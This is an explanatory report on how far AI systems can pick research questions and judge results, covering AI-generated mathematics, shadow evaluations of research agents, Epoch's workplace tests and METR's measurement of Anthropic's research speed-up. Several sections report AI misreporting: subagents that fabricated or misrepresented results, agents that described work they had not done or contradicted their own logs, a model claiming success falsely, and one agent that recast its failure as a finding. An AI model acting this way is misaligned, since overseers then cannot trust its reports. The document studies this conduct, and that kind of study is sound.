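Before the experiments, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be more effective, giving them an average of 6.00 against 4.83 for the human ideas. Afterwards, the AI ideas averaged 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. This final difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. But the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures, which is strong evidence that reviewers had overrated them before the experiments.

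Reviewers of a written idea have to guess what the experiments will find, and fluent writing can make a weak method sound promising. This is a serious problem for any process that picks research directions by having people or models read proposals. The problem may be smaller in TASTE, because a model wrote all of the proposals, so none had the advantage of sounding more like a model's work than the others.

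The AI ideas dated from 2024, so the result can't be applied directly to current systems. The failure of Claude's pre-written ideas in the weak-to-strong project and Hall and Myers's results on picking questions suggest that the weakness lasted into 2026. However, neither study repeated Si and colleagues' blind comparison. Current agents can also run a small trial of an idea for a few dollars, so they don't have to judge it from a written description alone. Si and colleagues proposed using such results to help choose ideas.

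### Where mathematical problems come from

In mathematics, a proof checker can settle whether an answer is right without years of waiting, but someone still has to choose the problem.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so roughly one in eleven led to a published result. Most of these results needed only one prompt. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI used the prompt to tell the model to find a full solution even if the problem was "open", meaning it had no known solution.

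OpenAI staff chose the 4,000 problems, drawing on questions that mathematicians had already asked. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports, citing The New York Times, that they built new test sets from unsolved research problems once the company's models could solve school olympiad problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* also reports that OpenAI expanded its tests because the existing ones had saturated. So the company was looking for hard tests of a model, and the results that mathematicians received were a by-product.

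Competition also affected the choice of problems. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it directed its model at the Millennium Prize Problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. That would mean the model needed little direction once it had a problem. The exceptions included work on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said that people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves. His doubt is about how much help the model had, not whether the proofs are correct.

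### Does the proof answer the intended question?

About 45% of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, according to a November count by the mathematics blog Xena Project. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at 42% of the main results. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean proofs. The error broke one argument and a construction that two other papers relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen other papers.

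When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement at the top of the code follows from the rules of mathematics. Someone still has to check that this statement expresses the question mathematicians had in mind, and that the accompanying paper makes the same argument as the code.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example of a mismatched argument. They asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof that

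p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot silently corrected this and returned Lean code that passed the check. The theorem is true and the code proves it, but the written proof is still wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result uses five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according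 to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. This worst-case result doesn't rule out systems that translate most texts well, and people can't be sure of resolving every ambiguity either.

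A dispute over Yang–Mills theory shows the other kind of mismatch, in which the theorem may not be the one people asked for. The Millennium Prize problem requires a proof that this theory, which underlies modern particle physics, exists as well-defined mathematics and has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI announced in October that it had proved existence. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit points out that the official description of the problem accepts a weak form of existence only if the proof also establishes other properties. He argues that OpenAI proved only the weak form. A proof checker can't resolve this objection, because it concerns what the people who set the prize meant by "existence".

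For famous problems, comparing the formal statement with the original can be much easier than checking the proof. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and had full confidence in it. The hypothesis fits in one sentence, so specialists can make the comparison without reading the proof.

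Obscure or newly invented questions are harder because perhaps nobody has stated them precisely before. When Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a 1979 question about the limits of efficient calculation, it said in the documentation that no human mathematician had checked the proof. It also warned that Lean doesn't establish whether the formal statements capture everything in the paper, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI called its October collection raw research data, which leaves the mathematicians who read it to do much of this comparison.

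### What "no human input" covered

In the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, it is fairly easy to tell which parts came from people. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. With *n* variables, there are 2ⁿ possible choices. The hypothesis held that, in the worst case, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) time, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

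Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The problem, however, came from people. About 25 years earlier, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which says that no such algorithm exists, and hundreds of studies had since relied on it. Before a model worked on the question, people had stated it precisely and knew how much the answer would matter.

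People also took charge of the review. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, a computer scientist who had long doubted the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent examination of both results, as The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports. OpenAI's Lean code again differs slightly from its paper, proving a weaker time limit that still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*.

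The discovery is still impressive, because once someone had supplied the question, a model did what experts had failed to do for decades. It also suggests that directing a model can take people very little effort when a field already has a list of precise, important questions, which most of AI research lacks.

### Who decides which results matter?

In October, OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and mathematicians then made their own selections. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that the main result on the Riemann zeta function would have earned a person an immediate Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found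 only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Both assessments can be right, because a collection this large can contain historic results alongside many that few people needed.

Models can also give opinions on which discoveries are important. Mowshowitz reports that someone asked GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to rank recent discoveries, and Fable 5.1 gave 59 of its top 100 places to results from the October release. Nobody has tested such rankings against later developments, and the TASTE results are a reason to be cautious about them.

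Even experts may be using a poor measure when they count solved problems. In *Slopocalypse*, Woit argues that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, although their real goal is new understanding. People who solve a hard problem usually learn something they can explain to others, so for a long time solutions and understanding came together. But a model can produce a correct proof that nobody understands. Impagliazzo similarly says that the thinking behind a solution is often worth more than the solution. If they are right, a system could keep solving well-known problems while contributing less and less of the understanding that made those problems worth posing.

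### Questions that came from a system

Few public cases exist in which an AI system may have posed a question that experts then valued. In one, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. He left the mathematical choices to the model. According to Anthropic, Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. Sumner asked it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. His messages were mostly encouragement, such as "keep going".

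That attempt did not prove the hypothesis, but it produced a new result about the zeta function. Claude downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found it and had other copies of itself try to prove it independently. It then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check the work. Claude had noticed that something it wasn't looking for might be worth reporting, which is part of choosing what to study. But a person had picked the area, and the two mathematicians who examined the result worked for Anthropic, the company that built Claude.

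The October release may contain a stronger case. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. Infobae reports that they suspected the model had posed those questions itself, but OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. Each group of papers can also include consequences of its main result, so the model may have chosen some of the smaller questions even where people had supplied the main one.

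If the suspicion is correct, models are already contributing questions that experts find surprising, and perhaps valuable. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to publish all their prompts, which would help settle whether it is correct, but OpenAI did not publish them for this release.

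## Can AI systems carry out an open-ended study and judge the results?

Many studies in AI research have no equivalent of a proof checker to determine whether they succeeded. Someone who wants to know whether a language model's personality divides into separate traits has to decide what counts as a trait, which experiments would settle the question and how much evidence is enough. An AI system that takes over the study has to make those decisions too, which makes its work hard to grade.

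### Grading research without a fixed score

Most benchmarks for research agents compare an agent's work with something people have already done. PaperBench, for example, has agents replicate published machine-learning papers and grades them on rubrics that the papers' authors helped to write. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, points out that these comparisons are possible only because a person did the research first. They can't show whether an agent's new finding is valuable.

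The alternative is to judge the finished work directly. This takes an expert, because a paper can read well even when its experiments were not run as described, and a proper check can take days. Few experts have that much time, so some developers have turned to conference peer review, where experts review papers for free.

### Why acceptance by peer review is weak evidence

Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2, a system from 2025, generated small studies, ran the experiments and wrote them up. Its developers entered three manuscripts for double-blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by Zochi, its own system from 2025, although people had helped to prepare the manuscript, review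 it and answer the referees.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that such acceptances are weak evidence of research ability, partly because reviewing is noisy. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tested its review process in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. About half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of accept-or-reject decisions.

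Both committees reject most submissions, so disagreement on a quarter of all papers means disagreement on a large share of the accepted ones. Suppose a conference accepts 25 of 100 papers. If a second committee keeps only 12 or 13 of those and replaces the rest with papers the first one rejected, the two disagree on about 25 papers. NeurIPS found about this level of disagreement, which means a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

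The other problem is that AI-generated papers are cheap to produce, so a developer can submit many and report only those accepted. If each weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. AI Scientist-v2's developers disclosed how many manuscripts they had submitted, but one acceptance out of three at a workshop can't show how reliably a system produces good research.

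### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues published a different method, called shadow evaluation, in July 2026 and revised their paper in August. They give a well-funded agent the central question of a study that is not yet public, then ask the researchers who did the study to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer because the study isn't public, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

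They ran the method on two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026:

- The Personas paper asks whether a language model's personality divides into traits that people can measure and control by adjusting the model's internal weights.
- The TabPFN paper concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. The task was to design an alarm that sounds when new data has drifted so far from the old that the predictions are getting worse, without knowing the correct answers.

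The researchers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped to set the budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 inside OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had $3,000 of model credits, separate funds for chips and full web access. The time limit was five days, which the researchers later extended to six. The agent could also start subagents, which are further copies of the model with their own tasks. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agent could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

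People stepped in three times. They fixed a bug in the harness, gave the agents an extra day because the agents had submitted drafts they themselves rated as weak rejections, and asked for a more readable rewrite.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
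| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Neither paper came close to acceptance. David Africa of AISI, who reviewed the Personas paper, called the experimental choices bizarre and thought the agent had settled on its results after the fact. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the TabPFN agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

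#### What the agents did well

The agents handled the engineering well, overcoming every technical obstacle except the bug in OpenClaw. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators. Of the eleven who answered a question about errors, nine expected the agents to get stuck in error loops.

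Both graders also said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and each paper contained something of interest. Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The Personas agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

The researchers found no significant reward hacking either. The agents started with attractive claims and gave them up when the evidence went against them. Subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. This is a better record than agents had in many of the fixed-score loops.

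#### Where the studies went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures: poor judgement about what publishable research requires, uncreative responses to design flaws, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and a tendency to lose track of instructions. These failures made each other worse.

The Personas agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and planned to compare three methods. It got some basic positive results from the first method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, with more than 100 hours left. Both agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, where a good idea could easily fail. They started with their most ambitious ideas, so testing this way left them with their weakest ones.

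Neither agent started again. Instead, the TabPFN agent changed its goal and argued in a paper that the kind of detector it had failed to build could not exist. The set-up may have encouraged this, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had failed. But it could have restarted by giving the problem to a new subagent with no record of the earlier attempts.

A shortage of resources doesn't explain the outcome. The Personas agent spent just over a third of its model credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although both could check their spending at any time and had been told to use what remained. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models underestimate how much they can do in an hour because they have learned from human writing how long work takes. According to the leaderboard for PostTrainBench, the model-training test, GPT-5.5 also stopped early, and people had to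 prompt it to continue each time.

Because of the lost instructions, both papers ran onto a tenth page. The limit was nine, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

### Agents that found faults and left them in place

The agents' own reviews never once recommended acceptance. They also raised many of the objections that the human graders made later.

| Paper | Original author's criticism | Agent's own final review |
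|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Personas | One of the measures may be circular | A fixed list of words may track the topic, not how wordy the answer is |
| TabPFN | A few failed signals don't show that none can work | Six failed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | Little is new compared with earlier work | The method is standard and mostly confirms what people already expected |

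The agents could often detect a serious fault but responded to it poorly. When a review attacked the basis of a study, they added caveats or made a smaller claim. Africa noticed that each time the agent discarded a hypothesis, the next one was narrower and less interesting. Revising a paper this way makes it more honest but no more useful, and the heavy hedging was one reason the graders found the writing so hard to follow.

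The reviews were also less helpful than the table suggests. They listed fatal problems alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both about the same weight. The reviews mostly recommended a weak rejection where the experts saw no case for accepting the paper. This may have suggested that a few more revisions would be enough. One of the outside tools, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, was much more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

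If AI reviewers can recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as a training signal, and Kirgis and colleagues think progress might then be quick. Their experiment can't show whether the reviewers can tell good work from bad, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Testing this would require giving the reviewers strong papers as well, ideally including the originals.

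### How much do two rejections prove?

Most people in the survey thought that the harness, the software around a model, might cause a failure. A reader of the essay Kapoor and his colleague Arvind Narayanan published on their site, AI as Normal Technology, raised the same objection. Budgeting time, calling in critics and deciding when work is good enough may depend as much on the harness as on the model.

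As a partial check, Kirgis and colleagues had already repeated the TabPFN study with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness for its own models, with the same time and budget. When the agent stopped early, the harness had another copy of the model review the paper, then gave the agent the review and had it continue working.

The agent ran into many of the same problems. Its experiments were too small, it contributed nothing new, and its draft had badly formatted figures. It mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving almost 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses, so it had little left when it began to scale one up. It improved on the earlier runs in one respect, by finding a real dataset that had drifted over time. It also registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result honestly.

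That makes the harness a less likely explanation, though one repeat on one paper can't rule it out. OpenClaw's bug forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and each reset erased some of the agent's memory of the project. Using a model to improve the harness didn't help much. When the researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the logs from some pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on a single example. More reasoning did help, since pilots in which Opus 4.8 worked without it produced much worse papers.

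The sample is very small. Before the experiment, the collaborators' median estimate of an agent's chance of a weak acceptance or better was 30%. An agent with that chance on each of two papers would fail on both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so two rejections are compatible with quite a capable agent. The low scores and the detailed logs are stronger evidence than the number of rejections.

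The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Any such bias probably didn't decide the outcome, because the agents' own reviews found many of the same faults, and whether a paper meets the page limit is not a matter of opinion. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that several members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which may have biased them too. The core team attributes the agents' failures to a lack of creativity, but some co-authors attribute them to faulty reasoning or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

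The most important caveat is that nobody gave a skilled person the same question and six days. The original study took months and used far more computing, so the experiment doesn't show that the agents did worse than people would have in the same time. However, the agents did fail to use the time they had.

The tested models are no longer current either. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. They plan to run more papers with Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which now have successors.

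### Tests in other fields and with newer models

*Real science is harder than benchmarks* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method in the natural sciences at about the same time. As Kirgis and colleagues describe it, specialised research systems wrote full papers, and experts compared them with published studies. The experts had not written the published studies, so they had less reason to favour a particular approach, but they also knew less about the question. The studies were already public, so the systems might have come across the answers.

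*Into the Unknown*, from October 2026, covers more models and problems. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested nine systems on 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Ten specialists from American national laboratories prepared the problems. Each system received a recent paper and had to write a follow-up in a direction the paper's author had chosen, which produced 135 papers in total.

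GPT-6 Astra graded every paper four times against the author's criteria. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes three stages of criteria, which cover first research integrity (for example, whether the reported numbers match the recorded ones), then completeness, and finally whether the work meets the standard a scientist in the field would expect. A paper has to satisfy every criterion in a stage to pass it.

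No paper passed all three stages, and only 21 passed the first, which assessed integrity. The standard is severe because a paper must meet every criterion in a stage to pass it. If a stage had 20 criteria and a paper had a 95% chance of meeting each one independently, it would pass only 36% of the time. The differences between models are therefore more informative than the fact that no paper passed all three stages. Of the 21 papers that passed the first stage, GPT-6 Astra wrote 11, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. Every paper by the other six models, including Opus 4.8, had at least one integrity violation.

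This seems to contradict Opus 4.8's clean record in the shadow evaluations, probably in part because the two studies counted different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for deception that made a result more attractive, while a single mismatch between the described method and the code was enough to fail the integrity stage in *Into the Unknown*. Kirgis and colleagues also told their main agent to check its subagents' work. But the faults that *Into the Unknown* found were not all small. Most often, the systems described work they had not done, and some reported numbers that contradicted their own logs.

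Two of the most common faults were poor self-checking and recording a problem without fixing it. The agents in the shadow evaluations also left problems noted in their reviews unfixed, so this second fault extends beyond two AI papers and one or two models.

GPT-6 Astra produced the best results but also did the grading, which is a reason for caution. Scientists who checked the grades agreed with all of its verdicts on the direction of the research, but with only about two thirds of those on scientific quality. It therefore seems much better at judging whether a paper addresses the right topic than whether it is good science.

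*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, a test that lies between open-ended research and a fixed score because it measures the result but leaves the method to the agent. The agents had to invent a training technique that would match a recent one by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper describing that technique. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

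This was a hard comparison because researchers publish the techniques that worked, not the many that failed. An average idea from a human expert might also have fallen well short. Even so, 15% is far below what agents achieved on weak-to-strong supervision, where they beat the human baseline by a wide margin. The article also warns in its subtitle that an AI will claim to have succeeded when it hasn't.

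An agent can also choose and carry out a whole study. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that set its own questions and produced five finished papers. The only research input from people was a sentence or two naming the area. AI reviewers judged the papers to be at or near workshop level but below main-conference level, and gave them low marks for novelty. Nobody has compared these judgments with human decisions, so they have the same weakness as the self-reviews in the shadow evaluations.

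### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models could do its own staff's open-ended work, which includes planning research projects, analysing data and writing up findings. In its October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The score is the share of an employee's rubric that the work satisfies (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task.

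In the next round, which Epoch published on 17 November, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports average scores of 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Claude Fable 5.2. The two models score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so that index doesn't capture a large difference in how well they do this kind of work.

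A model that scores 82% may do less than 82% of the job, because the items it satisfies may be the easy ones and a person still has to find and repair the rest. In October, for instance, models proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

The finding that no model met the standard also reflects how Epoch selects tasks. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from the October round because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will always fail the tasks that remain. Those failures would show that some of the work still needs people, but not how much.

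Models are getting closer to doing some of the remaining work. In November, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but not an employee's. The best Claude model's average score was 65% in October and 82% in November, while OpenAI's best stayed at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, that is a large gain for one company in less than a month.

Other early reports on Fable 5.2 suggest progress. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics, and that the researcher Ethan Mollick got interesting and useful original academic work from it. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick writes that the model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual computer work, and that its gaps no longer come from simple errors. These reports don't say how many attempts failed,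 and people had already posed the physics problems. But they cover a stronger model than any in the shadow evaluations, and nobody has yet published a shadow evaluation of it.

#### Judging their own results

On the research tasks in Epoch's November round, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. These weaknesses have more to do with judgement than technical skill.

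In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Nothing in the data was false, and a program that checked the numbers against the logs would have passed them. To catch the mistake, someone had to suspect that the experiment was at fault, which is a matter of interpretation.

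The agents in the shadow evaluations, by contrast, identified the faults but failed to act on them. They had a separate reviewer with instructions to be critical, which may explain part of the difference. But being critical is not enough for a reviewer that compares alternatives. Epoch found that models preferred their own output even when the human work was better. A model with that bias may keep a first attempt it should discard, and it may stop too soon if it also decides when a study is finished.

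## How much do AI companies still rely on their researchers' judgment?

Epoch's tests cover a handful of tasks at a time. AI companies use their own models for research every day, so their internal records should give a fuller picture of which jobs people still do. Anthropic has disclosed the most, first in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* and then by giving METR access to its data for eleven weeks. These disclosures reveal much more about how fast the work goes than about who decides what to work on.

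### What Claude does at Anthropic

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure includes only production code that the company can trace to Claude.

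The typical engineer also merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates productivity gains, because it counts lines without accounting for their quality. METR (2026) adds that the eightfold rise could come from a very large speed-up in coding or a much smaller one, depending on how useful the extra code is.

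Claude's 80% share doesn't show how much code people still write, because that also depends on the total. If the typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything that engineer merged in 2024. People may well write less than before, though, because some of that 20% is automatically generated and some is Claude's work that the company failed to trace.

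Some of the new code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, so without Claude the company would probably have left the errors unfixed.

Anthropic tracks how often Claude completes the tasks that engineers give it. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation. Within about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This work would normally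 take two or three days.

Another Claude model classifies a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked and the user didn't have to correct it. Its ratings may be too generous because the two models are so similar, and they are based only on the session, so they could miss a fault that an engineer finds a week later. The mix of tasks also changes as engineers learn what they can delegate. These problems make the exact figure of 76% unreliable, but they would have to be very large to explain a rise of 50 percentage points in six months.

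### Who sets the goals?

Each of these measures covers only work done after someone has chosen a goal. With the crashing jobs, an engineer had already decided that the crashes were the problem to solve. Claude had to work out how to find the cause, which takes considerable skill, but nobody asked it to decide what the team should work on.

Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals, in both engineering and research. It says people still have an advantage in judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach has reached a dead end.

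This statement has less data behind it than the figures for code. The closest evidence in the essay is the study of next steps in research sessions, which covers choices within a project and can't show who would pick the better project. The statement therefore rests mainly on the experience of people who work with Claude. They are well placed to notice a gap, but they also have some reason to believe their own part of the job is the hardest to replace. The statement is also six months old, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

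AI is taking over evaluation from people faster than it is taking over goal-setting. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can be merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents.

That test favours Claude because it includes only bugs that engineers had missed, not those that engineers caught and Claude would have missed. The result is good evidence that Claude's review adds to human review, but not that it could replace human review.

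A company can hand most of its work to AI systems and still depend more than before on the people who choose among the results, because code has become easier to produce and there is more to judge. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown. Its staff also come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, so someone has to turn down more of them.

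### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about how much AI helped them. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said in informal Slack polls that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

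Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the 12x figure as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and a gain for one person doesn't produce an equal gain for the company. For instance, a researcher who prepares experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for chips to run them on, or may finish many more experiments that turn out not to matter.

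Anthropic has similar doubts about its March poll and expects that the real productivity gain was somewhat lower than fourfold. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that Anthropic should state, in precisely defined terms, what it believes the true speed-up to be, and that ideally an outside party would survey and interview the staff.

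The March poll covered the kinds of projects people would have been working on regardless. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it also holds the choice of projects constant. Even if the answer of 4x were exactly right, it would not show whether Claude could have chosen the projects.

METR and Anthropic had already disagreed about the survey of 16 staff in the company's February 2026 risk report. In a review that May, METR (2026) said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research, and that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought the report's argument did not account for the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it completely. If that can happen, a company's continued need for researchers doesn't show that its progress is still slow.

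### METR's measurement of the speed-up

METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to measure the speed directly for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

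The team held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance that excluded the most sensitive ones. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it received in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It included:

- benchmark scores for internal models
- the efficiency of training methods and the computing power used for training
- staff numbers, and records of which staff were responsible for which progress
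- code output and spending on AI agents
- staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously

For its main estimate, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per month since October 2025 / points gained per month before

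If Anthropic's best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the acceleration is 1.9. This figure compares rates of improvement, and doesn't mean that the models are 1.9 times as capable or that a typical research project takes about half as long.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate from the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
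| METR's range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |

METR's main estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku documentation because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included is more of a problem. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier figures were too low, some of the acceleration would come from a slow start that made later progress look faster.

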